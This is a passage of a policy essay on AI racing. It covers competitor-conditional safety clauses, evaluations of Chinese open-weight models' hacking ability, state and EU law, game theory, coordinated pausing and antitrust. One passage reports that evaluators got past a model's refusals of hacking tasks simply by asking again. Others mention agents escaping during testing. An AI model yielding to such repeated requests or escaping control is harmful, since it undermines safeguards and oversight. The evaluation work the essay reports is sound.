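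DeepSeek's own published results put the same model only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which a developer could not have trained its model on. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, similarly argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that people often run private tests through outside hosts, which may degrade a model and exaggerate its lag. This is less likely to explain CAISI's figure, because CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

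UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had since narrowed. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that the best closed models made in April 2026.

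A lag measured in months can hide tasks that the trailing model can't do at all. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

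Its successor may be much closer. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, after Epoch AI's latest estimate. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model scored 81 on Moonshot's cyber benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor, and was only 3 points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key test. These are the developer's own results and need independent confirmation. Z.ai's tests put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on overall cyber ability.

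### How weak are their safeguards?

A rival's safeguards can be weak or strong regardless of how far behind it is in capability. The government tests found few safeguards that stopped an attacker. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network.

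These tests don't rank Chinese safeguards against American ones, because the testers switched off the outer protections found in the public versions of the American models to measure the models' full ability. A fair comparison would test both countries' models with all protections switched on, then check which protections remained after an attacker had modified the open-weight model.

Moonshot's data filtering is a different kind of safeguard, since it limits the model's knowledge instead of which requests it will fulfil. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar unfiltered version. The filter worked, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, apparently because better general coding skills carried over. Colville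 adds that an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked the filtered model first among open-weight models on cyber and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds.

In October, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that its effects might not survive further training aimed at restoring the missing knowledge.

Developers can also use the time before they publish a model's weights to warn those at risk. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber abilities, and first warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This protects the organisations it warned, but it does not control the model after release.

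### Could one of these models trigger a relaxation clause?

In cybersecurity, a Chinese open-weight model could plausibly trigger OpenAI's section 4.3, which requires a rival model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on UK AISI's short tasks. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution, so this result does not rigorously confirm that GLM-5.2 has High capability. OpenAI could get better evidence by running its own tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it could easily show that an open-weight model's safeguards were weaker than its own.

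The limit on overall risk would still restrict what OpenAI could do next. OpenAI could try to cite a rival's High model when relaxing safeguards on a Critical model, because Section 4.3 doesn't explicitly require the rival's model to be Critical too. But attackers cannot get Critical abilities from a model that lacks them, so removing OpenAI's safeguards would add substantially to the risk. A rival six months behind can at most set the benchmark for abilities that OpenAI's models had six months ago.

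Suppose OpenAI sells a model for a year and an equally capable open-weight model appears halfway through. OpenAI's misuse filters would give full protection for the first six months and perhaps much less afterwards. If the lag fell to two months, full protection would last only two months. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) sees this shrinking lag as the main implication of UK AISI's findings.

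None of this helps OpenAI relax its biological safeguards, because section 4.3 applies to each capability area separately and UK AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities.

OpenAI would have much weaker grounds for invoking its competitor clauses over a suspected model than over a released one. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has one annex on Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyber force, and another annex that is classified. Even if secret evidence of a dangerous military model existed, OpenAI would find it difficult to share information showing that its own safeguards were better, as section 4.3 requires. Such a model should not count under section 4.2 either, because that section refers to what other companies have deployed.

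Other frameworks require less proof. Microsoft's comparison with open-weight models has included Kimi K3.1 Pro since the day its weights were released, and Google DeepMind may take the model into account too.

One of Anthropic's promises to delay applies when all competitors are careful. A single secretive competitor is enough to cancel it, if that competitor has a highly capable model or is about to get one. Colville reports that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests. But if Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies such as OpenAI and Google, which are more likely to deprive it of a clear lead.

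### Do unreachable rivals make domestic rules futile?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, set out the worry behind this argument in the September essay that called for a slower pace. He wrote that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". There is also evidence that unprotected models already do harm. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. California could not have prevented this by requiring stricter filters from OpenAI.

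Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody can say how big a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it should be, none had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet the fear of losing persists. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate.

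Her objection means that those who call domestic rules futile should say how large a lead would change their minds, though it does not show that the current lead is large enough. Even a temporary lead is useful. If safeguards keep a new hacking ability from most attackers for six months, software companies with access to the model can spend that time finding and fixing flaws. The same delay helps less in biology, where a vaccine or better protective equipment could take years to reach everyone.

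Open-weight models can also be hard to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Compressed to half that size, they would still need about ten. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a company that hosts the model. Governments can regulate many of those companies, although SB 53 does not. This obstacle matters less for better-funded attackers and does not apply to smaller models.

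American export controls make the best AI chips harder for Chinese developers to buy, which may slow both their training and the services they offer abroad.

Those services give Western governments some influence, because a company with customers does not want to lose them. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Price is one reason businesses choose these models. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Governments could require safety tests before businesses or public bodies use such a model. A Chinese developer that wanted those customers would then have a reason to improve its safeguards, even if no regulator could fine it. But attackers also benefit from the low price and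 would ignore the requirement.

The committee's finding about extraction is another reason to doubt that American restraint would simply hand China the lead. If Chinese developers depend partly on American models, American developers have some influence over their pace. A slower American frontier would give Chinese developers less to copy, and better protection against extraction could also slow them.

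The futility argument also applies mainly to rules against misuse. If OpenAI's agents escape during testing, DeepSeek's conduct does not reduce the damage.

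## Can laws that bind developers one at a time restrain a race among them?

Laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act can restrain a race if they reduce what a developer gains by being less careful than its rivals. They bind each company separately, but every company knows that its rivals have the same duties. Whether that is enough depends on how high the law sets its minimum, who can lower it, and whether anyone tracks the risk that all the developers create together. These factors matter even when the law covers every developer in the race.

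### How a legal minimum changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each of two developers gains a point by being lax, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up lax and get 2 points each instead of 3. Suppose a law now requires caution. Let F be the penalty for being lax, measured in the same points, and p the chance that a lax developer has to pay it. On average, being lax then costs p × F:

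| | B cautious | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − pF |
| A lax | 4 − pF, 1 | 2 − pF, 2 − pF |

If p × F is more than 1, each developer does better by being cautious no matter what its rival does, so each gets 3 points and pays no penalty. If p × F is less than 1, both stay lax and the law only costs them money.

A company might welcome a law that restricts it because the same law stops its rivals from undercutting it by taking less care. Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Anthropic (2025) used the same phrase when it endorsed the bill, and warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

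*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned before SB 53, offers seat belts as a precedent. The US government has required them in new cars since 1968, and the report finds that the requirement did not make American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones. It also acknowledges that a government can regulate cars within its borders more easily than it can regulate computing technologies.

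The penalty has to be large enough to deter developers, though. If a point is worth $50 million in profit and a lax developer has a one-in-five chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. California could exceed that amount under SB 53 only by proving more than 250 violations, while the European Commission could do so with a single fine on a large developer. Lost customers and private lawsuits could add to the deterrent in both places.

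In the assurance game, where each developer prefers caution as long as the other is cautious, a much smaller penalty can help. If q is the chance that the rival is cautious and f is the expected penalty, caution brings 1 + 3q points on average and being lax brings 2 + q − f. Caution is therefore better when

q > (1 − f) / 2.

Without a penalty, a developer will be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. An expected penalty of 0.6 points lowers that threshold to 20 per cent. Disclosure also helps, by giving the developer evidence about q. If a rival's published reports show that its safeguards work, the developer has less reason to relax its own out of suspicion. Disclosure alone would not make two developers careful in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by being lax even if it knows the other is careful.

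A legal minimum also limits how far developers can lower their safeguards under clauses like OpenAI's section 4.3. In the earlier example of four developers, three with high safeguard scores could drop to 11 out of 100 by citing a fourth that scored 10. If the law required at least 60, the fourth would have to improve, and the others could fall only to 61. That would still be a large drop from 90, and some companies might start to treat the legal minimum as good enough.

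Developers could try to agree on a minimum safety standard themselves, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. A statute avoids this difficulty because companies can each obey it without agreeing on anything with one another.

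### When developers write the minimum themselves

The game above has a fixed minimum, but under SB 53 each developer writes most of its own minimum in its framework. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards can therefore amend the framework instead of breaking it. The harm from amending, c, comes from bad publicity and awkward questions from customers. The developer will amend the framework if c is smaller than the expected penalty for breaking it, and break it if c is larger.

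Suppose the expected penalty is 5 points, far more than the 1 point needed to keep both developers cautious, but amending a framework reduces a developer's payoff by only 0.2. A developer that amends its framework and becomes lax while its rival is cautious gets 3.8 points, more than the 3 it would get by staying cautious. Raising the penalty to 50 points would not change this, because the developer avoids the penalty by amending its framework.

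Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same objection, arguing that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Few companies would publish such a statement, because it would badly damage their reputations. They are more likely to weaken their frameworks gradually. The first developer to remove a promise may face a week of critical headlines, while the fifth can describe the change as normal industry practice. Because removing a promise does less damage to a developer's reputation as more developers do it, disclosure may restrain the start of a race to the bottom better than its later stages.

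The minimum is harder to change in the EU, where the Code of Practice requires even an amended framework to be state of the art. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted something similar in the United States. It preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature had passed by November 2025, which required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted a federal agency with the power to set and revise minimum standards.

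Detailed standards can become obsolete, however. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill that Newsom vetoed before SB 53, and told KQED that its precise tests would have been "too rigid" for such a fast-moving field. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more optimistic about detailed rules in general. It points out that California builders still put up houses every day under rules that fix the height of each stair, and says the building code reached this balance through "significant trial and error". That precedent is less reassuring for AI, where an error could be catastrophic. A general duty to keep risk reasonable would stay useful longer than a list of tests, but companies and regulators would argue more about what it requires.

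### How every developer can comply while total risk rises

Even a minimum that developers cannot rewrite usually applies to one model at a time. Suppose the law forbids any release with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a serious failure, and every release is exactly at the limit. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year depends on how many releases there are:

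| Developers | Releases by each developer in a year | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 14.8% |

The total risk rises almost sixfold, even though every developer obeys the law, because three more companies have joined the race and all the developers release models more often. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes anyone responsible for the number of developers or the pace of their releases. No single developer could calculate the total risk, because each knows too little about its rivals' models.

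Individual risk assessments also omit the developers' effects on one another. Suppose developer A releases a new model and B, afraid of losing customers, halves its testing time to catch up. B's chance of a serious failure rises from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. A's decision has added 0.3 percentage points to the total risk, but A's assessment excludes this increase because the failure would come from B's model. B's assessment records a risk of 0.5 per cent, which is within the limit.

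*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on climate change to argue that policymakers can fully understand the cumulative effect of many separate decisions only by simulating use at scale, "rather than merely testing individual models". SB 53 implements many of the report's transparency recommendations but does not require anyone to run such a simulation.

### Accidents, misuse and structural causes

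In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) provide terms for describing this gap. They distinguish accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, from misuse, in which a person uses the system unethically. They argue that both descriptions tend to focus on the last step before the harm, and that a structural perspective should also consider the incentives and competition that led to that step.

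Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first treated the death as a simple accident and blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

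SB 53 and the EU AI Act both focus on harms that a particular model could cause, such as helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Structural causes, such as competition between developers, do not need to be listed separately because they make those harms more likely. But a developer's report could accurately describe a failed safeguard without mentioning that the company had skipped a month of testing because a rival was about to release a model.

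Zwetsloot and Dafoe believe that in many situations the risk would hardly change if one person or company behaved differently, which seems to count against laws that deal with developers one at a time. But they also say that governments often relieve structural pressure at home through regulation and legal liability, as long as everyone involved knows the rules. A law requiring every maker of self-driving cars to leave emergency braking on would have bound each company separately, but it would have changed the incentives of all of them by removing the competitive reason to switch it off, as Uber's engineers did.

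Such a rule would work partly because an inspector can check whether a brake is on. A company under pressure can much more easily persuade itself that it has met a duty to reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle to structural measures within a country is that regulators are short of resources and competence.

Some structural risks involve neither an accident nor misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the argument, still debated among historians, that European railways contributed to the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely. The trains worked as intended, so safety rules for individual trains would not have helped. Rules for individual AI models might not help either if the danger came from how quickly countries or companies felt they had to act.

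### Limits on each power plant and a cap on the total

Pollution control offers a precedent for moving from individual limits to a limit on the total. In the 1970s, the US government limited how much sulphur dioxide a new power plant could emit for each unit of fuel it burned. Total emissions could still rise if plants burned more fuel or more plants were built. In 1990, Congress capped total emissions from power plants and let companies trade permits to emit.

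Suppose ten plants each burn a million units of fuel and may emit one kilogram per unit. Together they can emit 10,000 tonnes. Five more plants of the same size would raise that to 15,000 tonnes without breaking any rule. If the government instead issued permits for 10,000 tonnes, the new plants would have to buy some from the existing ones, and the total would stay the same.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act resemble the older rules, which still made each plant cleaner than it might have been. Regulators could not simply copy the cap for AI, because nobody can measure a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe as accurately as regulators can measure and add up tonnes of sulphur dioxide. A cap would also work better for loss-of-control risks than for misuse risks, because the misuse risks from rival models overlap when attackers can switch between them.

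Trading would also be much harder to defend. A tonne of sulphur dioxide does similar damage whichever company emits it, although the damage varies by location. But a permit to take a catastrophic risk might end up with the developer most eager to race and least able to judge the danger. Governments could instead cap something measurable, such as the computing power developers use for training, but this is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting models are.

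### Sound banks in an unsound system

Banking shows how companies can endanger one another while each follows a rule meant to keep it safe. Suppose ten banks each have assets of 100 and capital of 8, and must keep capital of at least 8 per cent of assets. Each then loses 1, which leaves capital of 7 and assets of 99, a ratio of about 7.1 per cent. To get back to 8 per cent, a bank can sell assets worth 11.5 and use the proceeds to repay debt.

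If only one bank does this, prices hardly move and the bank becomes safer. If all ten hold similar assets and sell at the same time, prices may fall. A fall of 2 per cent in the value of the assets they keep would cut each bank's capital to 5.25 and its ratio to about 6.1 per cent. Every bank would then be weaker than before it started selling, even though each did what its supervisor wanted.

After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators added rules that take account of the whole banking system. National authorities can make all banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast, and the banks whose failure would do the most damage must hold extra capital at all times. Supervisors still apply these rules to one bank at a time, but authorities set the requirements after looking at the system as a whole.

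This is the more useful comparison for AI, because it shows that a duty on a single company can also address a collective danger. In the eight-developer example, a regulator that counted releases could keep the total risk at 2.5 per cent by lowering the limit for each release from 0.5 to about 0.08 per cent. The EU's AI Office has some of the information this would take, because it receives reports from several developers. But under the Code of Practice, each developer chooses its own limit, and nobody adjusts those limits for what the others do.

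The comparison with banking fails because AI risks are harder to measure and AI disasters are harder to stop. Bank supervisors can read a capital ratio from a bank's accounts and have studied many past crises, while no test can distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance of an AI disaster from a 0.08 per cent chance. A central bank can stop a panic by lending money, but no institution can recall an open-weight model or reverse the release of a pathogen. An AI regulator would therefore have to act earlier than a bank supervisor and with worse evidence.

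### What rules on disclosure, procedure and acceptable risk can restrain

Different parts of the laws restrain different kinds of racing, and one statute can combine several of them.

| Type of rule | Example | What it can restrain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53's frameworks and model reports | Secret cuts to safety, and cuts made from unfounded suspicion of rivals | Cuts that a developer is willing to admit |
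| Procedure | The EU Code's requirement to finish a risk assessment before release | Skipping tests to save time | How much risk the developer accepts afterwards |
| Acceptable risk | The EU Code's bar on proceeding if a model's risks are unacceptable | Releasing a model that fails the test | The number of models, the pace of releases and pressure on rivals |

Disclosure restrains a race best when developers would rather be careful but do not trust one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts a "race to the top" if developers publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because anyone who fell behind would attract scrutiny. This argument depends on verification. The report cites a 2024 index in which major developers averaged only 31 per cent for transparency about how they reduce risks, and it points to tobacco companies as evidence that an industry can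 distort what the public knows.

SB 53 requires most of the disclosure but no routine verification. Illinois has gone further with the first law to require outside safety auditors, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office. An auditor's report would give rivals better reason to believe that a developer was careful than the developer's own word. It would show that the developer's standards were high enough only if the auditor also had to judge them.

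Procedural rules can slow a race by making every developer spend time on the same steps. If each must finish four weeks of testing before a release, none can get ahead by testing for only one week. But if the law requires a test without specifying how thorough it must be, competition will push developers towards the fastest test that satisfies the regulator.

Of the three, only a rule on acceptable risk can stop a release after a developer has completed all the paperwork and told the truth. Such a rule restrains a race most when someone other than the developer sets the limit, and no current law in California or the EU provides for that.

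### What the laws' supporters now say about racing

Senator Scott Wiener said that voluntary commitments from industry "are not enforceable" after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill. Two years later, he joined the main sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws in asking developers for another voluntary commitment. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called coordinated efforts to slow development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems. They wanted developers to negotiate an agreement that outsiders could verify.

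The appeal to companies is striking because Bores and colleagues have the most reason to defend laws that deal with developers individually. But they said that an agreement should not replace government action, and that they were appealing to companies because government moves slowly. This is not quite an admission that such laws cannot work. On their account, a faster legislature might have achieved more with the same kind of law.

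In July 2026, almost seven months after SB 53 took effect, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the pace of AI development, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported. According to Fortune (2026), the statement said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control that pace deliberately.

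Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction since it endorsed SB 53. By September 2026, Amodei wanted common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article from early December, reports that Amodei has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Such a limit could bind each developer separately and still slow the whole race, provided a regulator could measure the speed and enforce the limit on the fastest developers.

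## What could bind developers jointly?

Competitor-conditional clauses exist mainly because no developer can count on its rivals to be careful. An arrangement covering several developers could remove that reason. It might define the safeguards they all need, set conditions under which they must all stop, or limit how much danger any of them may create. People inside and outside the industry proposed versions of all three in 2026, but almost nothing that companies or governments have agreed to so far restricts what a developer may build.

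### What have the proposals of 2026 committed anyone to?

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement mentioned earlier, employees of frontier developers asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Some of the signatories run these companies. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, put the total number of signatories at 1,324 and named Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might one day need to slow AI development and that it hoped to help build the tools. Neither the statement nor OpenAI's response committed any company to a slower pace.

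Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay's three steps. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits that inspectors could verify. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

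*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman's promise to match the evaluators was the most specific response. Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. According to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, a French news article from Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive works when the customer is at risk, but it is much weaker when the customer gets a useful coding tool and someone else suffers the cyberattack.

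On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and its reported terms include no common limit on risk or speed.

### Shared standards

A shared standard could settle what "comparable safeguards" means in OpenAI's clause and make Anthropic's promises more effective. If outside assessors certified each developer against the standard, Anthropic could more easily get the strong evidence about competitors that would trigger one of its promises to delay. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations could serve as a first draft of the standard.

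An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, proposes a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A federal agency would supervise the organisation and its auditors, who would verify compliance. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes how such bodies can audit their members and punish them by withdrawing membership, certification or access to a market.

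FINRA has power over its members partly because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. A developer that disliked the rules of a purely voluntary body could leave, and OpenAI could then invoke section 4.3 by citing that developer's weak safeguards. A voluntary standard would therefore reduce honest mistakes about rivals, but section 4.3 would still allow OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

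### Pauses triggered by a test result

Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose in *Coordinated pausing* that one developer's failed safety test should stop several developers at once. Suppose developer A finds that its new model can help design a dangerous virus. A stops training the model, holds back its release and limits access to similar models already on sale. B and C are told of the result and do the same with their own similar models. All three also stop publishing related research.

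Developer A then contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under outside supervision. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause, for example by requiring harder and more varied tests.

This reverses the logic of OpenAI's section 4.3, because a rival's dangerous model becomes a reason to stop.

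Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who monitors developers | Who decides when to resume | Penalty for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Public criticism |
| Contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together | Contractual penalty |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
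| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor the most promising compromise between effectiveness and what developers might accept, but think the law should eventually require pauses. Under a contract, a developer can break the agreement and pay the penalty. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion and the penalty is $300 million, the company saves $700 million by carrying on. They suggest tying penalties to revenue to make this less attractive.

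The scheme does not define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause or how similar another model must be to fall under it, and both are difficult to define. Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leader might report a false alarm to delay its competitors, while a company that was behind might want a pause to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make such abuse riskier. Even an honest pause could end with a sudden jump in capability if developers spent it improving their algorithms on smaller models.

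A major developer that stays out of a joint pause can keep working while the others wait. If it started eight months behind and kept its usual pace, it would be only two months behind after a six-month pause. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were exaggerated, because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies were wary of how their own government would react to powerful language models. The last reason now looks weak, since Chinese developers publish models estimated to be four to eight months behind the American leaders.

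Developers of open-weight models also couldn't take part fully, because they could delay the next model but not restrict access to one that people had already downloaded.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Another Lawfare article describes coordinated pauses as possibly the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and as the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess many agreements under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it. They treat others, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

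Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output. If courts found that restricting output was its sole purpose, they would treat it as illegal per se, however compelling the safety argument. Developers would face less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable.

A safety argument may do little to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on price competition among its members. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous structures, which is close to the argument that competition makes AI developers cut safeguards. The Court rejected the association's argument because, under the Sherman Act, competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

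O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, considers whether the law on "learned professions", which include engineering, could allow a code of conduct for AI engineers. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to treat professional standards as automatically illegal, so a court might judge such a code under the rule of reason. Its defenders could then explain its benefits, though they could still lose. O'Keefe also notes that agreements among competitors not to make certain products are usually illegal per se.

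Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers hurt their own case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have presented delayed releases as a side effect of joint safety work.

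On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI company is now known. They allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of a deal, but successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful case can make companies cautious.

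Competitor-conditional clauses may appeal to developers partly because a company can publish its own rule for responding to rivals without making an agreement with them. Alaga and Schuett suggest the same approach for pauses, with each developer making its own commitment and not discussing it with the others.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition. *AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

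A European case against several carmakers suggests that an agreement to limit safeguards would also be risky. The carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. Two AI developers that agreed to relax their filters could face a similar accusation.

### What can developers share, and would official clearance help?

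Developers can exchange some safety information without agreeing to slow down. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies similar reasoning to AI. Developers take less antitrust risk by sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques than by discussing capabilities, training investment or release dates.

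Clauses that depend on competitors often require information that is risky for those competitors to share. For example, Anthropic cannot tell whether a competitor will soon have a highly capable model without learning something about that competitor's plans. A shared auditor could tell Anthropic whether the condition had been met without passing on the details.

Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talk about safety (Reuters, in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant ordinary safety talks and Amodei also meant talks about joint limits on development.

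Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern, Mondaq reports.

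Clearer guidance would still be useful. According to the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In November, contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, were still debating whether existing law was enough.

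New guidelines would explain which kinds of cooperation the agencies do not expect to challenge. The Justice Department can also issue a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Neither would stop a state or a subscriber from suing, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. Full protection would require an act of Congress. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that, by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

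A law that restricts all developers avoids much of this difficulty. US courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition.

### Licences with a fixed limit on risk

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a powerful model. The regulator would refuse if the model's absolute risk exceeded a fixed limit, whatever the developer's rivals had done.

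OpenAI could keep section 4.3 under such a system, but could use it only to drop safeguards that the licence didn't require. However, if the law limited only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from existing models, a careless rival could still make a dangerous model acceptable. The regulator could also tighten the limit for each model as the number of releases grew, as in the earlier comparison with banks.

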